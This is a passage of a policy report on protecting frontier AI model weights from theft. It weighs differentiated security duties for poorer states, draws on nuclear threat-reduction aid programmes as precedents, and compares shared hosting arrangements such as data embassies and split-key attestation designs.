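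Late entrants have a historical grievance. The leading developers spent years building their businesses at around SL2, while a newcomer might have to reach SL5 before earning anything. Developing countries make the same complaint about rich countries that industrialised with no limits on their emissions. It's a fair reason for incumbents to pay more, but it hardly justifies letting newcomers repeat their lax security, because models are now more dangerous and attackers know more about what to steal.

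The third premise is hardly in dispute, since some of what SL5 requires isn't for sale. The fourth is harder to assess. Climate negotiators could point to urgent needs. For example, *Can apparent bystanders distinctively shape an outcome?* quotes the argument that India still needs coal for programmes to lift millions of people out of poverty. A state that can buy access to a frontier model rarely needs to possess the weights that urgently. A state that fears losing this access has a stronger case, but what it needs is reliable access, and holding the weights at home is only one way to get that.

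Even if all four premises are true, they show only that burdens should differ. Relaxing a state's security requirements would reduce its burden, but so would having someone else pay for them.

### Emissions add up but security does not

The main objection concerns how countries' efforts combine. The climate responds to the total emissions of all countries. Suppose rich states emit 80 units a year and poor states 20, with a combined goal of 60. If the poor states grow to 25 units during a grace period, the rich states can still meet the goal by cutting to 35. This may be expensive and politically difficult, but a tonne saved in Germany fully offsets a tonne emitted in India.

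When there are several copies of a frontier model, the chance that at least one is stolen is at least as high as the risk at the weakest holder. If one state guards its copy badly, the others can't make up for it by guarding theirs better. Economists call this a weakest-link problem. Disease eradication is another example, because the virus can spread again from a single country that stops vaccinating.

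Zeng, Wang and colleagues describe the same problem in *Advancing a Global Framework for AI Safety and Governance*, a report for the World Internet Conference, an international organisation based in Beijing. They warn that a regulatory gap in any one country could grow into a global risk, and call this the "barrel effect", because a barrel holds only as much water as its shortest stave allows. They also recommend sharing responsibility according to each country's development, technology and governance. The two ideas are compatible as long as only the leading countries hold frontier models, because the report makes the models' developers responsible for assessing and governing the risks. Once a poorer country also holds one, the barrel effect is a reason not to give it an easier standard.

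A long grace period is especially dangerous because theft is permanent. The table shows the chance that a thief obtains one holder's copy before the period ends, assuming the yearly risk stays constant.

| Yearly risk during the delay | 1 year | 2 years | 5 years | 10 years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30% (poor security) | 30% | 51% | 83% | 97% |
| 10% (intermediate security) | 10% | 19% | 41% | 65% |
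| 2% (full standard) | 2% | 4% | 10% | 18% |

At the highest of these risks, a ten-year delay like the Montreal Protocol's would make theft almost certain. The model might no longer matter much by then, but a thief would more likely than not have a copy within two years. Developing countries did limited damage during their delay because they used small amounts of ozone-depleting chemicals, and a cap kept those amounts small. Capping the number of copies of the weights wouldn't work, since a thief needs only one.

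The objection is usually put a little too strongly, because other states can still reduce the harm from a theft. They can patch the software that a stolen model would attack, or screen orders for the DNA needed to make a pathogen. They can also lower the risk of theft from the poorly secured holder by sharing intelligence about planned break-ins or threatening to retaliate. However, none of these measures involves guarding their own weights better, and the benefits are much less certain than those of avoiding a tonne of emissions. The objection also does not apply to a copy that is clearly weaker than a model anyone can download.

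### The same level with different dates and payers

One reply is to follow the Montreal Protocol by keeping a single final standard and varying only the deadline and the funding. Varying the funding is easy to defend because the chance of theft depends on how well a holder guards the weights, whether or not a foreign government pays for the security.

A later deadline is harder to justify when the state already holds covered weights. Suppose such a state asks for two extra years, during which its yearly risk of theft is 30% instead of 2%. On the earlier assumptions that SL5 costs $400 million a year and a theft does $10 billion of harm, the state saves $800 million. The chance of a theft over the two years rises from 4% to 51%, which adds about $4.7 billion of expected harm. At a yearly risk of 10%, the extra harm is still about $1.5 billion. In both cases, the other parties would do better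 to pay the $800 million themselves than to grant the extension. At the 30% risk, this holds unless a theft would do less than about $1.7 billion of harm.

These figures are based on the assumption that $800 million can buy full protection straight away, but some measures take years. A state that needs three years to build a secure facility and vet its staff will still need three years if somebody else pays. During that time it could keep its weights in another party's facility, or restrict itself to models below the threshold. The second option resembles the condition attached to the original Montreal delay, except that the cap would apply to the models' capability instead of the quantity held.

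A treaty could be more flexible about duties that don't affect the chance of theft. For example, a state with fewer resources might get several more years to set up its own inspectorate if foreign inspectors did the work in the meantime. The treaty could also phase in paperwork and outside audits. These concessions would save far less money than allowing weaker security, but they wouldn't make the weights easier to steal.

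### A duty that begins when a state acquires weights

Another reply is to require nothing of a state until it acquires covered weights. The great majority of states would have no obligations at first, and the treaty could still set one level of security for all holders. The rule is sensible for preventing theft, because a state with no weights can't be the weakest holder.

The duty would have to begin when a state or company planned to acquire covered weights, and forbid the transfer or training run until the facility was ready. SL5 takes years of preparation, so a state that started only when the weights arrived would be an easy target during those years. Governments don't always control the timing. A private company may cross the threshold with its next model, as Moonshot did within about eight months of an earlier release. A foreign developer may also want to put its weights in a local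 data centre. In that case there's a good argument for charging the developer or its home state, since much of the income goes to them too.

This rule allows every state to hold frontier weights, but only some could afford to. A fixed cost of $400 million is 8% of spending for a government with a $5 billion annual budget, but 0.008% for one with a $5 trillion budget. The poorer government would almost certainly decide against holding frontier weights, and its decision would be treated as a free choice. A state that can't get the protected chips, or has no intelligence service capable of vetting staff, couldn't comply even if it had the money.

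Without help, a duty that begins on acquisition amounts to exclusion for many states. If a theft would be catastrophic, keeping weights out of places that can't protect them is justified on safety grounds. But the excluded states would be giving something up for everyone's safety, including that of the richest states, and could reasonably ask for something in return, such as guaranteed access to models or funding for compliance. Zeng and colleagues suggest another possibility when they call for countries affected by frontier AI to have a real right to supervise it. For instance, a state without frontier weights might receive the inspection reports on those who hold them.

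A funded route would be fair only if applicants could realistically use it. If a treaty promised help but let the established holders decide each case, they could protect their position by approving nobody. It would be fairer to set the conditions in advance and let a body that includes voting members from developing countries apply them. The Multilateral Fund's executive committee is a precedent, with equal numbers of members from developed and developing countries.

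### Uniform duties without enough money

Two international regimes show what can happen when every state must build the same capacity and pay for most of it itself. The revised International Health Regulations, the main treaty on the spread of disease across borders, came into force in 2007 and require every state to build "core capacities" to detect, assess and report outbreaks. Every state had until June 2012 to do so, with a possible two-year extension and, in exceptional cases, another two years. Richer states agreed to help with money only as far as possible, with no fixed contributions.

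Most states missed the 2012 deadline under the International Health Regulations, and most had still not reported full capacity two years later. The consequences of such gaps became obvious in West Africa's Ebola epidemic, when the virus spread in Guinea for about three months before health officials identified it in March 2014. In 2024, nearly two decades after adopting the duties, the parties amended the regulations to add a mechanism for coordinating finance.

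Lack of money isn't the only explanation. States assessed themselves, some of the capacities were hard to measure, and governments may neglect preparations for outbreaks even when they can afford them. Still, the regulations show that a common deadline has little effect on states that can't meet it. The extensions changed those states' formal obligations, but their ability to detect an outbreak stayed much the same.

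The other example is closer to weight security. In Resolution 1540, adopted in 2004, the UN Security Council obliged all states to keep nuclear, chemical and biological weapons away from terrorists and other non-state groups. States must account for, secure and physically protect sensitive materials. The measures must be "appropriate" and "effective", but the resolution doesn't define either word. The Council recognised that some states may need help, but only invited others to offer it.

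Implementation has been slow and uneven. Many states submitted their first reports late, and in 2022 the Council extended the monitoring committee's mandate to 2032 because much remained to be done. Governments with no nuclear material and little chemical industry had few reasons to put this work ahead of more urgent needs. The resolution's loose wording made it easier for states to comply on paper, but it also let each state decide how much security was enough. A treaty clause that required only "appropriate" protection for model weights would have the same defect.

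A state can choose not to hold frontier weights, which would make weight security less demanding for less-resourced states than the health regulations or Resolution 1540. The health regulations had to bind every country from the start because none can choose to have no viruses. Resolution 1540 also covers smuggling and financing, which can happen in states that own no dangerous material. Under weight security rules, most states would need no expensive facilities at first, so the available money could go to the few that hold frontier weights or plan to.

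Help may also work better than punishment where states are willing but unable to comply. In *Pragmatic pluralism*, Turobov, Coyle and Harding (2025) analysed 327 documents on AI from the African Union, the G20, ASEAN and APEC. They conclude that these bodies use capacity building, rather than sanctions, to enforce their rules. Their evidence is mostly the organisations' promises, and doesn't establish how well members comply. Slow improvement through peer support might be enough for rules on biased credit scoring, but a state with a badly guarded frontier model would need to secure it much faster.

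### Who has proposed the principle for AI

Zeng and colleagues make the most explicit proposal, naming the climate principle in their appendix as a model for AI, along with the special treatment developing countries receive at the World Trade Organization. They complain that developing countries often bear heavy compliance costs for rules they had little part in writing. They suggest AI development funds and bonds, with debt relief for countries that meet agreed targets. Such relief could in principle reward a state for reaching a security level, but the report doesn't discuss protecting weights. It also recommends the orderly sharing of algorithms and computing power with latecomers, which would tend to increase the number of parties with assets worth stealing.

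The report isn't an official Chinese position. One of its two leaders is a Cambridge academic, and its contributors came from universities and companies in several countries. The Chinese Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *Global AI Governance Initiative* puts equal emphasis on development and security. It claims equal rights for all countries to develop and use AI and supports assistance to developing countries, but doesn't give them lighter security duties. An equal right to develop AI could justify either a subsidy or a lower security standard, so China would still have to decide which it wanted.

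UN bodies have mostly concentrated on access and skills. UNCTAD's *Technology and Innovation Report 2025* points out that 118 countries, mostly in the Global South, are party to none of seven major international AI initiatives. It proposes a global AI centre to build skills and coordinate technical help, modelled on the climate regime's institution for assistance, the UN Climate Technology Centre and Network. It also warns that small companies may lack the resources to comply with AI regulation, especially in developing countries. In its 2024 final report, the UN High-level Advisory Body on Artificial Intelligence recommended a global fund for AI, mainly to widen access. The body's members served in a personal capacity, so the recommendation didn't commit any government.

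In *Guidance for the New Global Dialogue on AI Governance*, Camelli and de Mooij (2026) propose a voluntary trust fund or credit scheme as part of a wider plan for shared computing power, data and skills. They want states to develop the plan through the UN's Global Dialogue on AI Governance, an annual two-day forum. The Dialogue doesn't negotiate treaties, and the UN gave it no new money from its regular budget. It could help developing countries agree on a common demand, but it couldn't by itself oblige anyone to pay for a secure data centre.

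Writers on development have used the principle more broadly. *Cultural Rights and the Rights to Development in the Age of AI* (2025) cites its role in the Kyoto Protocol as a major example of how international law can tie a state's duties to its capabilities. The paper is concerned with human rights, and its example does not transfer directly to securing model weights, because a poor state that guards a dangerous model badly puts everyone at risk, whereas one that provides less health care mainly affects its own people.

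No published proposal appears to apply common but differentiated responsibilities to the protection of model weights. One likely reason is that people who invoke the principle focus mostly on countries that have too little AI, while people who write about weight security focus mostly on the United States and China. India's success in Paris suggests that developing countries could put the principle on the agenda if they pushed for it together. They would do better to ask for money than for exemptions, because the established holders would have a strong safety reason to refuse an exemption and a much weaker one to refuse to pay.

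## Funded security assistance and its nuclear precedents

Security assistance is money, equipment, training or staff that one party gives another to help it meet a security duty. The largest example began in 1991, when the United States started paying to protect and dismantle the weapons of the collapsing Soviet Union. Russia had far more dangerous material than it could afford to guard, and other countries would suffer if any of it were stolen. A small state with a frontier model would similarly struggle to afford to protect the weights, and a theft would harm other countries too.

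### Cooperative Threat Reduction

After a failed coup in Moscow in August 1991, American politicians feared that the Soviet government would lose control of its nuclear weapons. In November Congress passed an amendment by Senators Sam Nunn and Richard Lugar that let the Defense Department spend up to $400 million of its budget on destroying, moving and safeguarding the weapons. This became the Cooperative Threat Reduction programme. The Congressional Research Service's *The Evolution of Cooperative Threat Reduction* (2015) traces its growth into several programmes across multiple departments. By fiscal year 2013, when they spent about $1.65 billion, these programmes also worked in many other parts of the world.

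The main recipients were the four new states with Soviet nuclear weapons on their territory. The United States first negotiated an "umbrella agreement" with each, which settled the legal status of American staff and the customs treatment of the aid. It then signed a separate agreement for each project, and the Pentagon hired American companies to do the work. Recipients got equipment and services instead of cash. Woolf (2001) explains in *Nunn-Lugar Cooperative Threat Reduction Programs* that early projects supplied bullet-proof blankets, secure canisters and better rail cars for moving warheads. Later money went mostly to dismantling missiles and their launchers. The programme also gave grants to weapons scientists so they would be less tempted to sell their knowledge abroad.

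| Recipient | Notified to Congress by January 2001 | Spent by then |
|---|---|---|
| Russia | $2,015 million | $1,060 million |
| Ukraine | $616 million | $472 million |
| Kazakhstan | $162 million | $144 million |
| Belarus | $70 million | $69 million |
| Other | $276 million | $220 million |

The programme spent less than $30 million in its first year and only about a tenth of its $1.2 billion in the first three, partly because the umbrella agreements took so long. Kazakhstan didn't sign one until December 1993. A similar delay would put model weights at risk, because a thief could well take a poorly guarded copy before any work began.

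By January 2014 the programme had helped take 7,616 warheads, 2,531 missiles, 155 bombers and 33 submarines out of service. These totals overstate what the aid achieved. Russia had begun reducing its forces before much help arrived, and American officials accepted that it could probably have met its treaty limits without help. Ukraine, Belarus and Kazakhstan agreed to give up their weapons when most projects had barely started. The Clinton administration argued that the promise of aid had mattered more than the deliveries, because all three governments had wavered over the cost. This argument is plausible, and it suggests that a credible offer of help could persuade a state to join a treaty on securing model weights well before any money arrives.

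### Access, liability and secrecy

The United States wanted to confirm that recipients used its equipment properly, but it was slow to start checking. GAO, the audit agency of Congress, found in 1994 that nobody had audited any of the projects, though audits had begun by the following year. GAO later found that in a related Energy Department programme for weapons scientists, Russian institutes had received only about a third of the money and lost some of that to taxes and fees. Supplying equipment instead of cash made diversion harder, but it also put more foreigners inside secret sites.

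Russian officials kept Americans out of many of these sites, and in some cases demanded equal access to American ones. Donors also wanted protection from legal claims and local taxes. The umbrella agreement with Russia provided this protection, and the Pentagon warned in 2013 that it would have to start closing projects if a new agreement lacked it.

By then Russia could pay for much of the work itself, and its officials considered the one-sided access unfair. Some American analysts thought the complaint had merit. The agreement lapsed in June 2013. Work on nuclear materials continued under another agreement until December 2014, when Russia ended nearly all of it in response to American sanctions over Ukraine.

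Other donors had joined in 2002 through the G8 Global Partnership. The United States pledged $10 billion over ten years and the other members up to $10 billion, including $2 billion from Russia itself. According to the Congressional Research Service, funding had reached $21 billion by 2015. Recipients had to accept audits and site visits, exempt the aid from tax and protect donors from liability. Each donor funded the projects it considered most urgent, because no central body chose them.

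### Guarding nuclear material in Russia

The closest precedent for weight security is the US Energy Department's programme to prevent theft of the uranium and plutonium used in bombs. It worked in two stages. "Rapid upgrades" took 6 to 12 months and included bricked-up windows, stronger doors and a rule that two people be present whenever anyone handled the material. "Comprehensive upgrades" usually took another 18 to 24 months and added motion detectors, cameras, central alarm stations and computerised records of the stock.

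GAO's *Nuclear Nonproliferation* (2007) reported that the United States had spent $1.3 billion on securing nuclear materials and $920 million on securing warheads through fiscal year 2006. The Energy Department reported that it had secured 175 of the 210 buildings it planned to, in Russia and elsewhere. The spending on materials averages about $7 million per secured building, including training and other shared costs. The hypothetical SL5 bill of $400 million is more than 50 times as large and recurs every year.

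The count of 175 secured buildings was too high, because the department included buildings that had received the rapid upgrades but were still due for comprehensive ones. Its plan for the remaining work in Russia also left out two sites with vast amounts of material, because Russia wouldn't let the Americans in. An AI fund could make the same mistake by counting shielded rooms. The share of mock thefts that a site stops would be a better measure, though recipients would be reluctant to publish it.

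Maintenance was a problem throughout. In 2001 GAO's *Nuclear Nonproliferation* found that the department had no way to check periodically whether its systems still worked. Six years later the two governments still hadn't agreed on access for follow-up visits to 44 warhead sites. Congress told the department to hand full responsibility to Russia by January 2013, and later moved the deadline to 2018.

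GAO's *Nuclear Nonproliferation* (2020) assessed how well 25 Russian sites could keep their security systems running, using US ratings of areas such as training, maintenance and testing. Between GAO's 2010 review and the last assessments, mostly from 2012 to 2014, the number of high ratings rose by about half and the number of low ratings fell by about half. Many sites still had some low ratings, and some work was unfinished when cooperation ended. One site had several kilometres of incomplete fencing and guard towers. At another, Russia never signed the agreements for a $1 million guard building and a $300,000 software update.

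Very little is known about what happened next, because American staff could no longer visit. Outside experts told GAO that the sites had probably maintained their defences against intruders but were probably not doing enough to prevent theft by insiders, which the experts considered the greatest threat. Russian site managers had never given insiders the same priority. People GAO interviewed disagreed about whether Russian money had replaced the American funding. Donors can install cameras in two years but can't easily persuade managers to treat their own colleagues as a potential threat. An employee with legitimate access to model weights can likewise bypass many of the defences that a fund would pay for.

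Both governments made it hard to resume the work. Since fiscal year 2015, US law has largely barred new spending on nuclear security in Russia, and Congress later narrowed the grounds for exceptions. A developer whose guards depended on foreign money could similarly lose them over a dispute unrelated to AI. Newer programmes also risk losing foreign funding. Congress provided $161.3 million for nuclear security and safety work in Ukraine after the 2022 invasion, and GAO recommended in 2025 that officials write formal plans to sustain the work after US support ends.

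Assistance made the most progress when Russia was short of money and the worst gaps were easy to fix. It also sped up after Presidents Bush and Putin agreed in 2005 to accelerate it. It made the least progress at the most secret sites and on work that depended on Russian managers sharing American priorities.

### Removing uranium instead of guarding it

Some programmes took the material away. In 1994 the United States moved 600 kilograms of enriched uranium from Kazakhstan to Tennessee. According to GAO, 25 kilograms of weapon-grade uranium can be enough for a bomb, so the shipment could have made 24 bombs if all of it was weapon-grade. In 1998 the United States and Britain moved about 4 kilograms of highly enriched uranium from a reactor site in Georgia to Scotland. Removal has a great advantage over fences and cameras because it needs no maintenance after the donors leave.

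Removal is easier when the owner gets a substitute. American programmes helped convert research reactors to low-enriched uranium, which can't be used in a bomb without further enrichment, so scientists could keep their reactors. Other projects moved material from many buildings into fewer, better guarded ones. In 1997 the United States bought 21 nuclear-capable fighter aircraft from Moldova to stop it from selling them to somebody else.

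All of this needed the owner's consent. GAO's *Nuclear Nonproliferation* (2010) reported that programmes to consolidate and remove material had been less successful in Russia than the security upgrades. A laboratory that gives up its uranium may also lose research and funding, which probably explains some of the resistance. South Africa has likewise kept uranium from its former weapons programme. In 2009 GAO described a research reactor where even security upgrades had fallen up to four years behind, partly because the government hesitated to accept American assistance.

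### The IAEA Nuclear Security Fund

A state that doesn't want American contractors in its facilities can ask the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) for help. After the attacks of September 2001, the agency's members approved a plan against nuclear terrorism and, in 2002, set up the Nuclear Security Fund to pay for it. The fund depends on voluntary contributions, which in recent years have typically totalled tens of millions of euros annually, a small fraction of what the United States spent on its own programmes in 2013.

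Many donors earmark their contributions for a particular country or activity. This reassures their parliaments, but it means the agency can't always spend the money where the need is greatest. The agency also has difficulty making long-term commitments, because its income each year depends on that year's pledges.

The agency's methods may be more useful to AI negotiators than its budget. A state can ask for an advisory mission, in which foreign specialists visit its facilities and compare its laws and security with international guidance. Their report stays confidential unless the state decides to publish it. The state and the agency can also draw up a national support plan, which lists what the country needs, who will provide it and when. Donors can then fund different parts of the plan without duplicating each other's work. However, participation is voluntary, so a government with something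 to hide can avoid scrutiny by not requesting a mission.

### How model weights differ from uranium

Inspectors could weigh the uranium removed from Kazakhstan, and thieves could no longer steal it there. A state that hands over its model weights may still have a copy, and an inspector who watches someone erase every declared copy can't tell whether others exist. Nuclear accounting has gaps too, particularly because the Soviet Union never kept a comprehensive inventory. But each kilogram of uranium removed reduces the amount a thief can take, while erasing one copy of a model doesn't make the remaining copies less valuable.

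Hidden copies can also waste money spent on guarding declared ones. Suppose a recipient has one declared copy and one hidden copy, each with an independent 30% yearly risk of theft. The chance of losing at least one is 51%. If a fund then spends $400 million a year to cut the declared copy's risk to 2%, the combined risk is still about 31% (1 − 0.98 × 0.70), but the donors believe it's 2%. This problem is worst with governments that value a spare copy more than they fear a leak, because a recipient that fears theft has its own reasons to get rid of stray copies.

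A fund can partly get around this by controlling hardware. Running a large model takes many chips, which inspectors can count. If a state gives up its weights and the data centre that ran them, any remaining copy is much less useful to the state, but just as useful to a thief with chips elsewhere. Inspectors should therefore track the weights from the first day of training rather than try to trace copies years later.

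Secrecy is a bigger problem for model weights than it was for nuclear material. Whoever installs a security system learns where it is weak. An American contractor who knew the layout of a Russian storage site was a risk to Russia, but the United States was very unlikely to steal the plutonium. Copying a model is easier to hide, and the states best able to help with SL5 are among those whose intelligence services SL5 is meant to stop. A developer in a small state might reasonably ask whether foreign experts testing its network would report the flaws to the developer or to their own government.

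Several precautions would help. The donor could supply published designs and let the recipient's staff install and configure them, with encryption keys that the donor never sees. Specialists from several countries could work in mixed teams, which makes it harder for one government to keep a flaw secret. Reciprocal visits are another option. Russian staff visited American nuclear facilities under the old programme, which according to GAO helped them understand how modern systems guard against insiders. None of this removes the risk completely, because equipment can contain a flaw that its buyer can't find.

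Aid for weight security may also help the recipient build better models. Critics of Cooperative Threat Reduction similarly argued that each dollar of aid freed a Russian dollar for new missiles. Supporters replied that Russia received goods it couldn't turn into cash, and that without the aid it would have left the old weapons alone and modernised anyway. Who is right depends on what the recipient would have spent on security without the aid. If a fund provides $400 million of security to a developer that would have spent $150 million itself, it frees $150 million for chips and researchers, but it frees no money if the developer would have spent nothing.

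Protective equipment is harder to separate from productive equipment in AI than in nuclear security. A shielded data centre with protected chips can also be used to train the next model, whereas a fence around a plutonium store can't be used to make plutonium. A fund could limit this overlap by paying only the extra cost of protection, such as the difference in price between a protected chip and an ordinary one. Even then, a small developer that meets the security standard may be free to train models that it couldn't lawfully have trained before. Supporters of more competition will see this as the purpose of the fund, but it will be the main objection for those who want fewer frontier developers.

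### What an AI fund would pay for

An AI fund could divide its work into quick and slow parts, as the nuclear programme did, since the cheapest measures remove some of the worst weaknesses. The table shows one possible arrangement.

| Stage | The fund pays for | The recipient accepts |
|---|---|---|
| Assessment | A visit by outside specialists | Entry to the site and a declaration of every copy |
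| First 6 to 12 months | Storage on servers only, tighter access controls, outside testing | Fewer people with access, and mock attacks |
| Next few years | Weight enclaves, shielded rooms, the extra cost of protected chips | Inspections, and legal protection for contractors |
| Upkeep | Guards, staff vetting, replacement equipment | A rising share of the cost and continued testing |
| Withdrawal | Erasing the weights and providing a substitute | Checks on the remaining hardware |

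Upkeep deserves a larger share of the budget than it received in Russia, where some of the early cameras and monitoring equipment were obsolete by the time cooperation ended. Attacks on AI companies improve quickly, so a security system that nobody updates could become inadequate even sooner.

Supporting ten small developers at SL5 would take about $4 billion a year on the earlier assumptions. That is more than twice what the United States spent on all its threat reduction programmes in 2013. At that rate, the Global Partnership's entire $21 billion would last about five years. A fund with $500 million a year could support one such developer. The money would probably do more good if it paid for shared designs, advisory missions and the quick measures, which many holders could use, but that would leave some models without protection against the most capable states.

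States with frontier developers are the obvious contributors, because a theft from a poorly secured foreign laboratory could harm them as much as anyone. Their established developers could pay a levy, and rich states without frontier models could contribute according to income. Voluntary pledges would be a poor basis for the fund, which should have all the money a recipient needs to build its facility before it promises anything. For ten developers that each need three years to build, this is about $12 billion. Donors who could earmark their contributions would also tend to choose their allies. A committee balanced like the Multilateral Fund's would reduce this problem, though the largest donors might then give less.

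Money alone may not keep recipients cooperative, as Russia showed once its finances recovered. Belfield suggests offering access to the most advanced AI chips, which states can't easily replace. Under his proposal, only countries that follow an international agency's safeguards could import the chips, and the same agency would promote research and share the benefits of AI. He points out that many steps in making these chips depend on one to three companies, so suppliers could enforce the condition. Chip access wouldn't replace funding, because a poor state might accept inspections to get the chips and still be unable to afford the security that the inspectors expect.

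### Current proposals for AI capacity building

The UN has discussed AI funding mainly as a way to widen access. General Assembly resolution 78/311 calls for international cooperation on AI capacity building, and the Secretary-General has since reported on voluntary ways to finance it. Camelli and de Mooij build on both documents. Their proposed trust fund would help pay for regional computing centres, researchers' access to computing power, datasets in more languages, and AI tools that work by text message where internet connections are poor.

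None of the six annexes to their plan is about protecting weights from theft. The annex on frontier models covers testing, risk categories and disclosure. The UN advisory body's fund for wider access and Nevo's plan for American government facilities wouldn't pay a less-resourced state to secure covered weights either.

This omission is understandable. Camelli and de Mooij cite a UN agency's finding that more than 150 countries have none of the major data centres used for AI work. Most of these countries have no covered weights to steal, and they need electricity and trained staff long before they need shielded rooms. But a regional centre built with UN money might later host a capable model when nobody has budgeted for its security. Donors could prevent this at little cost by requiring SL2 from the start and choosing buildings that can take stronger protection later. Setting aside 5% of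 the budget for a $100 million centre would provide $5 million, not far below the average the nuclear programme spent per building.

### Whether aid rewards the wrong states

Critics could object that a fund would reward states for acquiring weights they can't protect, while states that responsibly chose not to acquire them would get nothing. The nuclear record offers limited guidance, because Ukraine, Belarus and Kazakhstan inherited their weapons when the Soviet Union broke up, rather than building them to attract aid. But they got American help after hesitating to give the weapons up, so having them improved their bargaining position.

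The more realistic danger is that security aid persuades a state that already half wants a model to acquire one, since a state gains little by acquiring a model just for the guards and encryption devices. Suppose a model is worth $300 million a year to a state but costs $100 million a year to develop and run and $400 million a year to secure. If the state had to pay for everything, it would lose $200 million a year, so it would not acquire the model. If a fund pays for the security, the state gains $200 million a year, while the donors spend $400 million and everyone faces the risk of theft from one more place.

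A fund could avoid this by requiring states to apply before they acquire the weights, and by supporting only projects whose benefits exceed the full cost, including security. It could also help states that don't acquire weights, for example by subsidising access to a model that somebody else secures. In this example, any arrangement that gave the state more than $200 million of value a year for less than $400 million would be better for both sides.

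The difficult case is a state that ignores the rules, acquires dangerous weights and then asks for help. Donors may have promised to refuse, but refusing would leave the weights badly guarded. On the earlier assumptions, $400 million of assistance prevents $2.8 billion of expected harm a year. The donors would almost certainly pay, and a government that foresaw this could ignore the rules and still expect help. Threatening to withhold security is therefore a weak deterrent. A more credible policy would be to secure the weights anyway and penalize the state in another way, for instance by treating the money as a loan or stopping further deliveries of advanced chips until the state complies.

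## Shared secure hosting of models

Shared secure hosting means keeping several parties' models in one protected facility or service, which they could not each afford on their own. If ten small developers reached SL5 separately, they would need ten guard forces, ten vetting teams and ten isolated networks. If they shared a facility, they could pay for most of this once. A state with fewer resources could also use a frontier model that someone else guards, without building anything itself.

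Parties that share a host have to trust it. How much trust that takes depends on who owns the weights, who holds the decryption keys, who runs the site, and who can authorise changes such as installing a new version, moving the weights or switching the model off.

### Four arrangements

| Arrangement | Owner of the weights | Holder of the keys | Operator of the site | Who authorises changes | Status in late 2026 |
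|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Foreign provider's interface | Provider | Provider | Provider or its cloud company | Provider | In wide use |
| Provider's sealed facility inside the user state | Provider | Provider | Provider or a local company | Provider, within local law | Designs and related services, none at SL5 |
| Data embassy | Whoever places the weights there | Owner | Owner or a company in the host country | Owner | A few for government data, none known for frontier weights |
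| Facility governed by several states | A joint body, or each member its own | Split between members | An operator the members appoint | Members, by an agreed vote | Proposed only |

Using a model through a foreign provider's interface is by far the cheapest arrangement for a state, because the state has no weights to guard, but it leaves all decisions about the model to the provider.

A provider can host its model in a sealed facility in the user's territory without handing over the weights. In a design published by Nvidia, the machines are on the customer's premises, but the model's provider keeps exclusive control of the weights and source code. The customer controls which data goes in, where the answers go and what the system may log. A government could therefore use a closed model while keeping its citizens' records in the country.

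The location of the chips is weak evidence of who controls the model. The Datatech Times' *OpenAI and Abu Dhabi launch machine-readable government platform* (2026), an article based on the company's announcement, describes a system that runs on chips in the United Arab Emirates and turns Abu Dhabi's government policies into rules a computer can process. A provider could hold all or none of the keys in such a system.

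The state that uses a data embassy owns it. Reed Smith's *A new framework for data embassies* defines one as a data centre in one country under the legal jurisdiction and control of another, and traces the idea to a 2017 agreement between Estonia and Luxembourg. Monaco also has one in Luxembourg, according to Semafor's *G42 pitches digital embassy plan to foreign governments* (2026). Demand comes mostly from governments that want to keep working through a war or disaster. *Boom in data embassies predicted as nations combat ‘digital bullseye’ risk* (Davison, 2026) reports a forecast by the research company Gartner that at least 15% of nations in volatile regions will have formal agreements by 2029.

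A state with a capable model and weak security could use the same legal form to keep its weights somewhere more secure. Gulf countries are the most eager to host. DGA Group's *Saudi Arabia introduces a draft Global AI Hub Law* (2025) describes a draft with three types of hub, including "private" hubs that the guest country alone would operate. According to TransPerfect Legal's *Saudi Arabia’s Global AI Hub Law*, outside companies could run "extended" hubs under shared oversight, and approved Saudi providers could run "virtual" hubs under the law of the customer's home country. Semafor reported in January 2026 that Saudi Arabia had not yet enacted the law. That month the Abu Dhabi company G42 (2026) began offering "digital embassies" based on agreements between governments, and claimed that its customers would keep full legal authority over their data and systems.

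Legal authority protects weights less well than it protects tax records. An agreement can bar the host's police from entering, but it can't stop the host's intelligence service from trying, and the host still supplies the electricity and controls the surrounding streets. Hosts may also have their own motives. For example, Computer Weekly reported in 2025 that analysts had expected the Saudi draft to help the kingdom obtain AI chips that American export controls kept from it.

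### Belfield's two options for a joint project

Belfield offers the most developed proposal for a facility shared by several states. He suggests that the United States, its allies and leading companies jointly train a frontier model in an American data centre, and he considers two ways to share the result. Users in every member state could reach the model through one central interface, or the project could transfer the weights to a licensed company or public agency in each state, which would adapt the model and sell access there.

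Belfield thinks a central interface is better protected against theft and misuse than transferring the weights to licensed bodies. But members may insist on transfer, which also gives users faster answers from a nearby data centre. Somebody would then have to monitor the licensed bodies to make sure they didn't copy the weights or train the model further in ways that gave it dangerous capabilities, a job Belfield would give to his proposed international agency.

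Giving member states their own copies of a model increases the risk of theft. If the central site has a 2% yearly risk and eight member states with equally secure sites receive copies, the chance of at least one theft in a year rises from 2% to about 17%. If each member's site has a 5% risk, it rises to about 35%. These members would be allies with capable intelligence services, so the risk could be higher for a wider group.

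Belfield compares the transfer option to an enrichment plant that ships low-enriched uranium to power stations. This makes the option look safer than it is, because power stations never receive bomb-grade material, while the licensed bodies would receive the complete model. A closer equivalent would be to send out a weaker or task-specific model and keep the full one at the central site.

Members could vote in several ways, but he thinks it more likely that the United States would decide and notify or consult the others, who could object or leave. His precedent is the F-35 fighter programme, in which a country's contribution affects how much technology it receives and how early it gets aircraft. Under either access option, one state could therefore authorise changes to a model that many states had paid for.

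### How several parties can lock one set of weights

A technical design can make it harder for any one party to act alone. The design below combines measures from the draft SL5 standard with published methods for hiding weights from whoever runs the machines.

The owner encrypts the weights before they leave its network, so anyone who intercepts them can't use them. Red Hat's *Enhancing AI inference security with confidential computing* describes encrypting and signing the whole package that contains the model.

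The manufacturer builds a secret identity key into each AI chip. When the chip starts, it computes a short fingerprint of the software it has loaded and signs the fingerprint with this key. The model's owner compares this fingerprint with those of software it has approved. Even a one-character change to the software gives a different fingerprint, and the owner can then refuse to release the decryption key. This process is called attestation. Red Hat wants it to be mutual, since a customer with private data needs the same kind of assurance as the model's owner.

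The parties can split the decryption key so that several of them must cooperate to use it. Suppose the key is a number K. The owner draws a straight line that crosses the vertical axis at height K and gives each party one point on the line as its share. A line through a single point can cross the axis at any height, so one party learns nothing about K, but any two parties can draw the line and read off K. Real systems do this with arithmetic on a finite set of numbers, and use a curve instead of a line if three or more parties must agree. The parties should combine their shares only inside a chip that has passed attestation, because an official who combined them on a laptop would hold the whole key.

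The parties still have to choose how many approvals to require. Suppose there are five parties, a thief has a 10% chance of compromising each one, and each separately has a 10% chance of refusing a legitimate request.

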